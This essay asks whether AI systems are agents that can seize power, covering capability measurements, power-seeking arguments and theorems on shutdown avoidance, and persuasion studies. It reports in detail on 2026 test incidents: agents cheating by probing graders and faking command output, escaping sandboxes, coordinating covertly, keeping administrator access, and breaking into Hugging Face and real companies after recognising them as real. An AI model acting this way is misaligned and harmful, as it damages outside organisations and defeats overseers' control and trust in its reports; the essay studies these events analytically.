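| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 to over 270 hours |

METR calls estimates above 16 hours unreliable because only 5 of its 228 tasks are that long, so a few successes or failures can change the result a lot. Even the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that abilities relevant to AI research were still getting harder to measure.

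The range for GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon instead comes from different ways of treating its attempts to cheat. METR (2026) found that it cheated more often than any public model it had evaluated in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out how the task would be marked.

This kind of cheating is a problem for both sides of the dispute. A model that finds a hidden answer has found another way to get a good score, which is more like an agent's behavior than a tool's. It is also closer to consistently pursuing the wrong target than to the scattered mistakes that Hägele and colleagues found. But METR thinks a test's prompts can affect how often models cheat, so the cheating rate doesn't show that a model has the same aim in every setting.

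Real work is also messier than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and can be graded by a computer. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic checks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares forecasts based on METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that the tasks AI can complete in real research are much shorter than the forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. Between June and October 2026, the length of the tasks AI could complete in OpenAI's own work with an 80 percent success rate grew much more slowly than forecast.

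Naam's evidence is a good reason not to treat a 16-hour horizon as two days of an employee's work. The trend is still upward, since models in 2026 complete tasks that were far beyond the models of 2023. But a model's horizon on programming tasks is a poor guide to whether it could handle a month of late deliveries and ambiguous emails for the box-buying firm.

### Consciousness and goals of one's own

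Some people deny that AI systems are agents because they doubt that the systems feel anything. The 2025 Quillette essay *Terminators and Parrots* treats these as separate issues. Its signs of general intelligence are goal-directed behaviour, volition and rational planning across many subjects, and it says a system could show all three without any inner experience. In its view, current models are goal-directed but not volitional. None of the tests above requires consciousness either, and a supplier who loses the firm's business loses the same amount whether or not the buying agent feels anything.

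A more serious objection is that AI systems have no goals except those that people give them. Western University's *We the Doomers* says that in computer science the goal has always come from outside the system. Its author once worked at IBM with software agents that decided which warehouse aisle should supply a bulk order, but somebody else had decided to fill the order. He thinks computer scientists have paid too little attention to the people who set such goals.

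In economists' models, a principal, such as an employer, hires an agent, such as an employee, who has their own interests. Problems arise when the principal can't see what the agent does. The box-buying firm is in a similar position if it sees only a monthly statement, because the agent could meet its target in a way the firm would have forbidden.

"A goal of its own" is also ambiguous. It can mean a subgoal the system chose, as when the firm wants a full warehouse and the agent decides to find a supplier in another country. It can also mean a tendency that training produced but nobody asked for, such as seeking a high score by any available route. Neither requires the system to invent a final purpose from nothing, and it isn't clear that people do that either, since many of their aims come from biology, upbringing and employers.

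The claim that AI can't hold power because it has no aims depends on whether a system can pursue a goal and choose the means, not on where the goal came from. The owners of a supermarket chain may set every target for its head buyer, but farmers still have to deal with the buyer's decisions. The origin of the goal matters more for deciding whose interests the power serves and who should answer for any harm. If the buyer ruins a farm while meeting the owners' targets, the farmer has a complaint against the owners too.

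## Does greater intelligence bring greater power?

A supermarket chain's head buyer has power over farmers because the chain buys so much of what they grow. An equally intelligent buyer who worked for nobody would have almost none. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that much writing on superintelligence blurs this difference between intelligence and power, often by placing animals, people and future machines on a single scale of intelligence, as if whatever ranked higher would dominate the rest. They instead distinguish capability from power.

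### How people became powerful

Narayanan and Kapoor draw their main evidence from human history. People today differ very little biologically from their distant ancestors, but their knowledge, tools and technology now let them alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor say modern humans would count as "superintelligent" compared with people who lived before technology. They see AI as another such tool, so they find no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use it.

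The writer David Chapman uses the same history to dispute a common argument that more intelligent machines would control our future, just as humans, who are somewhat more intelligent than chimpanzees, control the future of chimpanzees. He says humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Technologies that made humans much more powerful began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through cultural evolution. He adds that greater innate intelligence almost certainly didn't cause the dramatic gains in power that began with the industrial revolution.

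The blog post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* objects that the comparison rests on a single pair of species. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. Carlsmith takes the danger from AI seriously, but adds that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can control much of how they build and train AI.

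This history shows that intelligence isn't enough for power, though it still seems to matter, since chimpanzees had just as long to develop technology and never built a steam engine. AI systems also don't have to repeat the slow accumulation of knowledge, because they are trained on much of what people have written. Carlsmith points out that non-human agents could form groups and use technology too. The main thing an AI agent lacks is access, such as a bank account or a password, and people can decide whether to grant it.

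### Whether people decide what AI does

The physicist Max Tegmark compared AI to a meteorite heading for Earth and asked what will happen once machines outsmart people at every task. The Internet Governance Project, a research group on internet policy, answered that people decide which tasks AI performs. A guided missile steers itself, but towards a target its user chose. The group says machines have no values because only living things can prefer one outcome to another. Computers also depend on people for energy, materials and code, and they have an off switch. The group would worry more about a new life form, since viruses, cockroaches and rats compete well with people without being very intelligent.

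The group applies this reasoning to the drones that attacked soldiers in Libya's civil war in 2020. The drones could operate without a data link to a person, but people had programmed and deployed them, so the group holds people responsible. That is a good reason to blame those people, but it doesn't mean that a person picked each target. Similarly, the box-buying firm tells its agent to keep the warehouse stocked, and the agent decides which supplier to pay. The off switch helps only if someone notices a problem in time, and this firm looks at a statement once a month.

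Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends less on claims about what machines are. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say that many of the limits on AI's power are, and should be, outside the AI system, where a better design can't remove them. One way to limit that power, known in computer security as least privilege, is to give each program only the access it needs. Others include automatic cut-offs and making actions reversible. The firm could give its agent a login that works only with approved suppliers, have the bank enforce a spending cap, and delay each payment for a day so that the clerk can cancel it.

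With a more capable model, the agent would choose suppliers better, but the bank would still reject a payment above the cap. The agent could get around the cap if it persuaded the clerk to raise it or found a flaw in the bank's software. Capability is therefore distinct from power, but some capabilities help an agent gain power.

### Why almost any goal is a reason to seek power

People who expect AI systems to seek power don't assume that the systems will be greedy or afraid of death. Omohundro set out the basic argument in 2008. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, quote Bostrom's version of 2012, in which some aims are "convergent" because achieving them helps with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. The argument runs roughly as follows:

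1. A system pursues a goal and chooses its own steps. The buying agent, for example, tries to keep the warehouse full.
2. Money, access and freedom from interruption help with almost any goal. An agent that planted trees would need them as much as one that bought boxes.
3. A system that plans well and understands its situation will notice this.
4. It will therefore tend to seek these things, unless its goal or its circumstances make that too costly.
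5. People may want the same resources, or want to switch the system off, which gives it a reason to work against them.

AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* illustrates the conflict over resources with two people, one who wants everything to be red and one who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but the two are still rivals if there isn't enough energy for both projects.

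This answers part of the Internet Governance Project's case. An agent whose goal is to order boxes has a reason to stay switched on even without a survival instinct, because it can't order boxes while it is off. That is true even though the firm chose the goal. Carlsmith contrasts such an agent with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to resist cleanup.

The strength of an AI system's incentive to gain power depends on its goal and how far ahead it plans. An agent that orders stock for a warehouse gains nothing from influence it could use next year if it considers only tonight's order. Once the warehouse is full, extra money adds only a little security against future shortages, and trying to get it might lead the firm to shut the agent down.

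### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith turns the worry into an argument whose parts people can dispute separately. He claims that by 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. These systems will also plan in pursuit of objectives and understand what they could gain from power over people.
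2. There will be strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It will be much harder to build versions that would never seek power in unintended ways than versions that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that do enormous harm, on the scale of more than $1 trillion in damage.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
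6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Each premise's probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true, so the probability that all six are true is the product of the six probabilities. If each were 60 percent, the result would be 0.6⁶, or about 5 percent, and at 70 percent each it would be about 12 percent. These inputs are hypothetical, but they show that small changes in each premise's probability can more than double the result. Carlsmith's own estimate was about 5 percent in April 2021 and more than 10 percent in May 2022.

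Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such estimates. They call catastrophic harm from AI systems that act against their makers' or users' intentions "speculative" because the true risk may be zero, and research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled the question.

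If AI is only infrastructure, like a power grid, Carlsmith's first premise is false, because a grid doesn't plan. But today's AI agents already choose steps towards a goal, though only on limited tasks, so it is hard to maintain that AI in general is only infrastructure. Narayanan and Kapoor don't need that claim. They accept that AI's capability will probably keep growing, and mainly reject the claim that this growth will give it uncontrollable power. The closest of Carlsmith's premises to the claim they reject is that power-seeking will grow until humanity is powerless.

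Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that dangerous systems would get far enough to do great harm. In their example, a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips, and its owners shut it down and redesign it long before trusting it with anything important. This argument works for systems that misbehave openly, but Carlsmith's third premise covers systems that seem fine until they meet an unfamiliar situation, and a system could also behave well only while people were testing it. Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception an engineering problem and note that developers can examine a system's internals. But METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its submissions to learn how a task would be marked, which suggests that passing tests is weaker evidence of good behaviour than the paperclip example implies.

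### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner and colleagues stated part of the argument about instrumental goals mathematically. They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by taking actions. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that yields the most reward possible. They defined the power of a state as the average reward an optimal agent could obtain from there across many possible reward functions. This excludes the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't influence.

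Suppose an agent has to choose between two branches. The first leads only to being switched off. The second lets the agent choose between two outcomes, such as working on project B or project C. Every outcome is permanent and has a reward drawn at random from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. Being switched off has a reward too, since someone could build an agent that was supposed to stop.

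On the first branch the agent has to take what it gets, so the average reward is 1/2. On the second it takes the larger of two rewards. The chance that both are below some value x is x², which has the density 2x, so the average of the larger one is

∫₀¹ x · 2x dx = 2/3

The second branch therefore has more power, 2/3 compared with 1/2. It is also the better choice in two thirds of cases, because it has two of the three outcomes and all three are equally likely to have the highest reward.

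The preference for the second branch doesn't depend on drawing the rewards evenly. Any three different rewards, such as 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways. Being switched off gets the highest reward in two of these, and one of the projects gets it in the other four. The theorem generalises this swapping to sets of lasting outcomes. If one set contains a copy of another, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. In many models, being shut down is a single state that leads nowhere else, so for most reward functions, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward will avoid it.

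Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. They keep the maze and the ghosts but drop the usual score. For most reward functions, it is still best not to walk into a nearby ghost, because death leads to one final screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of other outcomes possible. The agent in the theorem has no instincts, so projecting human instincts onto machines can't explain the result. Some critics, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, have suggested that such projection explains why people fear power-seeking machines.

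### From the theorem to trained networks

The two thirds in the example is a share of possible reward functions, not the probability that a real AI system will resist being switched off, because developers don't choose rewards at random. The box-buying firm could reward its agent for stopping on request, although Turner and colleagues warn that it may be hard to specify rewards that don't encourage power-seeking. They also conjecture that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at others' expense, but their theorem is about keeping options open, which an agent can sometimes do without taking anything from anyone.

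The example also shows how the incentive can weaken. With n projects to choose from, the average reward on the second branch is n/(n + 1). Going from one project to two adds about 0.17, but going from nine to ten adds less than 0.01. If acquiring each extra option reduced the reward by 0.05, an agent would acquire the second but not the tenth. It would have a stronger reason to continue if more resources kept helping it achieve its goal.

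A more serious objection is that trained networks aren't optimal planners. Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors became less consistent the longer they reasoned or acted. AI Impacts adds that a system can tend to bring about an outcome in many circumstances without pursuing everything that would make that outcome more likely. For example, a chatbot can be polite in every conversation without trying to stay switched on so that it can be polite more often.

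*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner's follow-up, drops the requirement that an agent choose optimally. The agent needs only to be retargetable, meaning that changing a setting, such as its goal, can redirect it from one outcome to another. If most of the outcomes it could aim for require staying on, most settings will lead it to stay on. The results cover a range of ways of choosing, from optimal to partly random, and the paper applies them to what agents might learn in the video game Montezuma's Revenge.

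Turner later criticised his earlier framing, which treated a reward function as the goal a system ends up with. In training, a reward mainly determines how strongly each example changes the network's settings. A network rewarded for keeping shelves full might have learned that as a goal, or it might have learned only a set of habits that usually keep them full. Counting reward functions is therefore a poor way to estimate which goals trained systems will have. Turner considers the theorem about optimal policies a misleading way to think about AI safety, and says the follow-up makes the same mistake to a lesser degree.

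The mathematics supports the claim that if a system plans well enough towards a goal that leaves it free to choose the means, keeping its options open will often help it. Experiments are needed to find out how closely trained systems fit that description.

### Can AI forecast better than trained people?

Narayanan and Kapoor also make testable predictions. They accept that AI is far better than people at chess, where fast calculation matters, but they think few important tasks are like chess. Narayanan's slides on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay list writing as a task with intrinsic limits and medical research as one limited by existing knowledge.

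In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams with simple automated tools. They think skilled forecasters are already close to the irreducible error, the error that remains because the world is partly unpredictable.

The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting, illustrates this. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Suppose the available evidence gives a candidate a 70 percent chance of winning. A forecaster who says 70 percent will score an average of

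0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

If the evidence gives an event a 70 percent chance, a forecaster who says 80 percent will average a Brier score of 0.22, where lower is better. Nobody using the same evidence can expect to do better than 0.21, so if trained people already say something close to 70 percent, AI can improve on their forecasts very little. But if a new poll raised the chance to 90 percent, the best average score would fall to 0.09. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that the limit changes with the available data. An AI system could therefore beat a team of people by finding and using many more relevant sources, even if its judgement were no better than theirs.

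Scott Alexander objected that people evolved on the African savannah, where nothing selected them for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think they have reached the limit of forecasting accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never meant a biological limit, because human ability includes the tools people use, and AI is one of them. This reply is consistent with their view of history, but it makes their broader claim harder to test, because a person who may use any AI system can copy its forecast and never do worse than the AI. Their specific prediction is easier to test because the only tools it mentions are "simple automated tools".

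The Hindustan Times reported in September 2026 that AI had won a seasonal Metaculus Cup, a competition run by the forecasting platform Metaculus. The win counts against the idea that people will always have an edge in forecasting, but first place alone doesn't meet the prediction's terms. A rank doesn't show whether the lead was meaningful, and one season's result can depend a good deal on luck. A clear test would give the same geopolitical questions to AI and to trained human teams with simple tools over several seasons. Both sides of the debate would also have to agree in advance on what counts as a meaningful lead. Narayanan and Kapoor admit they haven't settled how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as overconfidence.

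### Can AI persuade people against their own interest?

They also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. Persuasion matters for power because an AI agent that can't get past a limit on its own might convince someone to remove the limit.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared leading AI models with human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, before and after exchanging messages with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes. They weren't told whether the persuader was a person or an AI model. The table shows how much each group of human persuaders shifted opinions, compared with a chat about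 a non-political topic, and how much further AI shifted them.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift achieved, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place. They improved by about one point, a gain that could have been due to chance. The AI still led by 4.1 points.

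The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37. Making more claims was associated with being more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate.

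In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence.

The experiments partly meet the prediction's terms, because AI clearly outperformed trained people. They don't show that it can persuade people to act against their own interest. People lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy, and they are often willing to donate a pound or less. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this objection to an earlier test in which people could give up a £20 bonus. A stronger test would involve a real loss, such as accepting a clearly worse contract, but researchers would need to protect participants from harm.

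So the prediction still stands, though one reason for it looks weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that people are near the limit in persuasion and that the slowness of human thought and writing rarely matters, but it mattered a great deal in these conversations. Better tools might narrow the gap, since canvassers couldn't use prepared answers because the researchers had disabled copying and pasting.

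The effects also faded. In a follow-up 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

Hackenburg and colleagues add that a persuasive AI won't necessarily reach anyone, since platforms control who can send messages. They find the consequences hard to predict. AI could concentrate influence among those who can afford the best models, or among the developers who decide which positions their models will argue for. If AI became cheap and widely available, it could instead help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals. In each case, people would gain power from AI's capability. The box-buying agent would have to persuade the clerk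 who sets its spending limit to gain power of its own this way. The experiments tested conversations between strangers, but the clerk works with the agent every month and could lose their job by agreeing.

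## Have AI systems taken control that nobody gave them?

An AI agent that can break into a system doesn't need to persuade anyone to give it access. Between April and July 2026, agents under test entered systems without authorisation at OpenAI itself, the AI platform Hugging Face and three other organisations.

These cases differ in how much the agents gained, and a scale of four steps makes them easier to compare. The lowest step is entry, which the box-buying agent would reach by logging into the firm's accounts with a manager's password. The second is use, such as raising its own spending limit. The third is lasting control, which the agent would have if it kept its access for a long time or regained it after the firm changed the password. The highest is control of physical equipment, such as the warehouse's forklifts.

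### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. Each task gave an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent had to use to retrieve a secret string of characters. OpenAI switched off the filters that stop its public models from carrying out attacks. It ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated environments without internet access, but they could still fetch software packages from a store inside OpenAI.

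Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart noticed one another's activity through this store and began leaving messages there. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with help from the research group Redwood Research, counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this message board between 8 and 13 July. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small minority found the board. About 700 of the 1,200 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 percent of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

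OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes the attack. The agents reached the internet through a flaw in the software store. On 10 July they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and on 11 July they got into Hugging Face's own servers. They ran commands on 41 of them, copied private data and four private code repositories, and gained administrator rights over part of the infrastructure. They went from access to one server to administrator rights in less than 13 hours.

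Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and cut the agents off on 13 July. It reported the attack to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI connected the attack to its models on 20 July, while investigating an alert about its own systems.

The agents had controlled those systems for longer. On 26 June, agents taking the same test gained administrator rights over OpenAI's software store and created a permanent account there. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. The store broke down under the agents' traffic on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline the next day, started a fresh copy and resumed testing on 7 July.

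By 13 July agents had used a different flaw to become administrators of the new copy. On 19 July agents running on another unreleased model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator rights. During the cleanup, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

OpenAI could have acted sooner. Agents in training had been leaving each other notes in the store since May, and by 26 May some had used the store to reach the internet. An internal team saw some of this around the time it happened. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed some signs and failed to act on others.

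### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI says the agents were looking online for solutions to their tasks, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would check the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They searched Hugging Face for details of the scorer so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so an agent could have cheated successfully by submitting the flag it had calculated, without the attack.

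METR used AI to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. One agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
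| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The first two counts are too close to show which reason mattered more. When limited to one main reason per agent, the classifier picked the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30. METR didn't have time to check these judgements carefully and considers the two motives hard to tell apart. METR also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, although that model had taken part in the attack.

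The 66 agents that looked for infrastructure or credentials fit the theory that such things are instrumental goals. One of the main coordinators also behaved as the causal test would predict. It hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs in the test, and it seemed to lose interest after other agents looked for a connection and found none. That suggests it wanted access only as a means. But its record ends soon afterwards, so it may have stopped because it used up its computing budget.

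### Whether to blame the test or the agents

People can also describe these events as the failure of a badly built tool, because the agents cheated mostly on tasks where honest work was unlikely to succeed. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and many of those may be impossible. OpenAI found that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from this group.

People had also removed the safeguards. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI later found that the rate at which a model attacked outside systems during the same test could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with the instructions and harness from OpenAI's products. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious.

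Other facts are harder to describe without treating the systems as agents. The instructions allowed only one way of getting the flag, and many agents wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task but went ahead anyway. Nobody had asked them to organise, yet one agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others introduced personal mailboxes, vetoes and signatures that proved who had written a message. Some agents ruined their own chance of passing to try something that might help the rest.

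When Hugging Face rejected requests from OpenAI's servers, agents sent them through an outside computer they had already taken over. In 96 of roughly 1,300 records, agents had faked the output of their own commands. They did this only in small trials, as part of an effort to deceive the automatic scorer, and METR found only weak signs that any agent wanted to deceive people.

A few agents held back. One refused to join the attack because it was malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data. Between three and six agents considered alerting a person, but none did.

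If the box-buying agent used a stolen password to raise its own limit, the firm's carelessness would explain how it could do this, but not why it did. Similarly, the faulty test gave OpenAI's agents a reason to cheat and the missing safeguards let them continue, but the agents still chose the route to Hugging Face. They adapted to obstacles in pursuit of an outcome, which is agency in the sense used here, even though the outcome was passing a test that people had set.

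OpenAI's training partly explains why the models acted this way. The company had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. It found that training had sometimes rewarded a model for getting around an obstacle in an unintended way, and that this behaviour became more common during one of the training runs. So OpenAI can be responsible for the attack even if the software that carried it out was an agent.

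### Three break-ins during Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look through 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic identified all three incidents on 24 July, and the two organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

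In each test, Claude had to find a flag in a fictional company's network. According to the instructions, everything was a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environments.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one. It took login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In every run, it eventually identified the company as real but continued the attack.

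Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious software package in a public software library. This required an account, which required an email address, and the email provider required a phone number. Claude tried and failed to get money for a number, then found an email provider that didn't require one. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

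Early in this run, Claude wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

In the remaining case, an unreleased test model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's web application. It stopped without being prompted once it had evidence that the target was real.

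Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure to give the models the right aims. That defence is stronger here than it would be for the attack on Hugging Face, because Anthropic had told Claude to attack and had given it false information about its target. It is weakest for Opus 4.7, which continued after working out that the company was real, although in two of the four runs it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. The search for a phone number still looks like agency despite Claude's false belief, because nobody had specified the steps and Claude changed its plan when one of them failed.

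### What the UK's tests measured

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it tests models under permissive conditions, with some safety filters off, to find out what they can do. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI ran 122 attempts at two challenges in which agents had to break into simulated networks. In 10 of these, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

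AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and ended the tests. According to its technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), the attempts failed and AISI knows of no harm.

Ten runs out of 122 is about 8 percent. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 14 percent, and the result also depends on how AISI set up the test. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that nobody had told the agents what they were forbidden to do on the internet. OpenAI adds that the instructions did say which networks the agents could attack and named several systems that were off limits. Even so, AISI hadn't expected behaviour this severe, and it saw signs of "novel, potentially deceptive behaviours", according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

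Anthropic's rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, isn't directly comparable to AISI's much higher rate of one in 12. Anthropic counted only successful break-ins, while all of the actions that AISI counted had failed. Neither rate measures how often an agent would do such things in an ordinary office with its safeguards on.

Outside testers have also run simulations with GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Astra attempted supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that the victim gets from someone else. It also created fake identities, and sometimes asked for permission and then continued without it.

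In OpenAI's own simulation of more than 54,000 tasks taken from its staff's use of its coding agent, however, Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI acknowledges that a model's awareness of being tested limits what such results can show.

Both sets of results could be accurate, because a model can behave better in everyday work and still attack outsiders in a hacking test. The rate of completed attacks also depends on skill, so a more skilled model can be more dangerous without being more inclined to attack. For example, if two models each attempt an attack in 40 percent of runs, and one attempt in six succeeds for the first model and three in four for the second, they complete an attack in about 7 and 30 percent of runs.

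### How far up the scale the cases go

| System | What the agents did there | When | Highest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's software store | Ran it as administrators and created accounts | 26 June to 5 July, and again on 13 and 19 July | Lasting control |
| Hugging Face | Ran commands and copied private code and data | 11 to 13 July | Use |
| Company with the same name as a fictional one | Took credentials and reached a database | During four test runs | Use |
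| Security company | Took credentials and used them | During one test run | Use |
| Company with the web application | Broke in, then stopped | During one test run | Entry |
| AISI's real-world targets | Made failed attempts | 25 to 28 July | None |

Only OpenAI's software store reaches the third step, and it barely does. Agents ran the store for nine days, and after OpenAI replaced it, they took over the new copy within a week of its return to service. Agents running on a different model also gained control through the keys left there. But the agents kept their access because nobody understood what they were doing. Once OpenAI understood, it took the store offline within a day during July's first clean-up, and it began removing the agents within a day of the alert on 19 July.

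At Hugging Face, the agents still running on 13 July didn't get back in after the company revoked their access. Some concluded that the service was down and decided to wait. This isn't strong evidence that people can always remove such agents, because the most important coordinators had all stopped running by early 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't establish.

None of these agents gained control of physical equipment. The nearest evidence is a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which Claude Mythos completed in about three of ten attempts, according to *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*, a second-hand account from Tech Jacks Solutions. A real plant might be harder to attack because it could have alarms, manual valves and staff who notice when a pump malfunctions.

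The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. The incidents in the table all came from tests of hacking ability, in which developers had removed safeguards and told the models to break into something. They show that AI agents can take control without permission, but they are a poor guide to how often agents doing other work will try.

### Electrical faults and bank runs

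Electricity and money also cause harm that nobody intended. When a power line fails, its load shifts to other lines, which may overload and fail too, so a local fault can black out a region. The break-in at Hugging Face was similar in some ways. A fault in a test spread through connected systems, and staff who saw an early warning let the test continue.

The comparison to a blackout fits the spread of the damage better than it fits the cause. A blackout spreads along existing lines, according to the same physical laws throughout. Electric current can't switch to another method, such as using a stolen password, when a circuit breaker opens. OpenAI's agents looked for another way in when Hugging Face turned their requests away, so blocking one route was less effective than a breaker would be.

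A bank run is a closer match. Depositors withdraw their money because they see others doing it, and together they can ruin a bank that none of them wanted to harm. The share of agents on the message board taking part rose from about 20 percent to more than 90 percent after one of them confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. A false rumour can start a run on a sound bank, much as a false belief about the scorer led the agents to attack when they already had flags that would have passed.

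Depositors in a bank run ask for money the bank owes them, and each gains by getting there first, whereas OpenAI's agents had no claim to anything at Hugging Face and shared what they found, sometimes to their own disadvantage. The depositors also start the run, and the money only moves when they withdraw it. The agents acted like the depositors, so the comparison doesn't support the idea that AI is like money.

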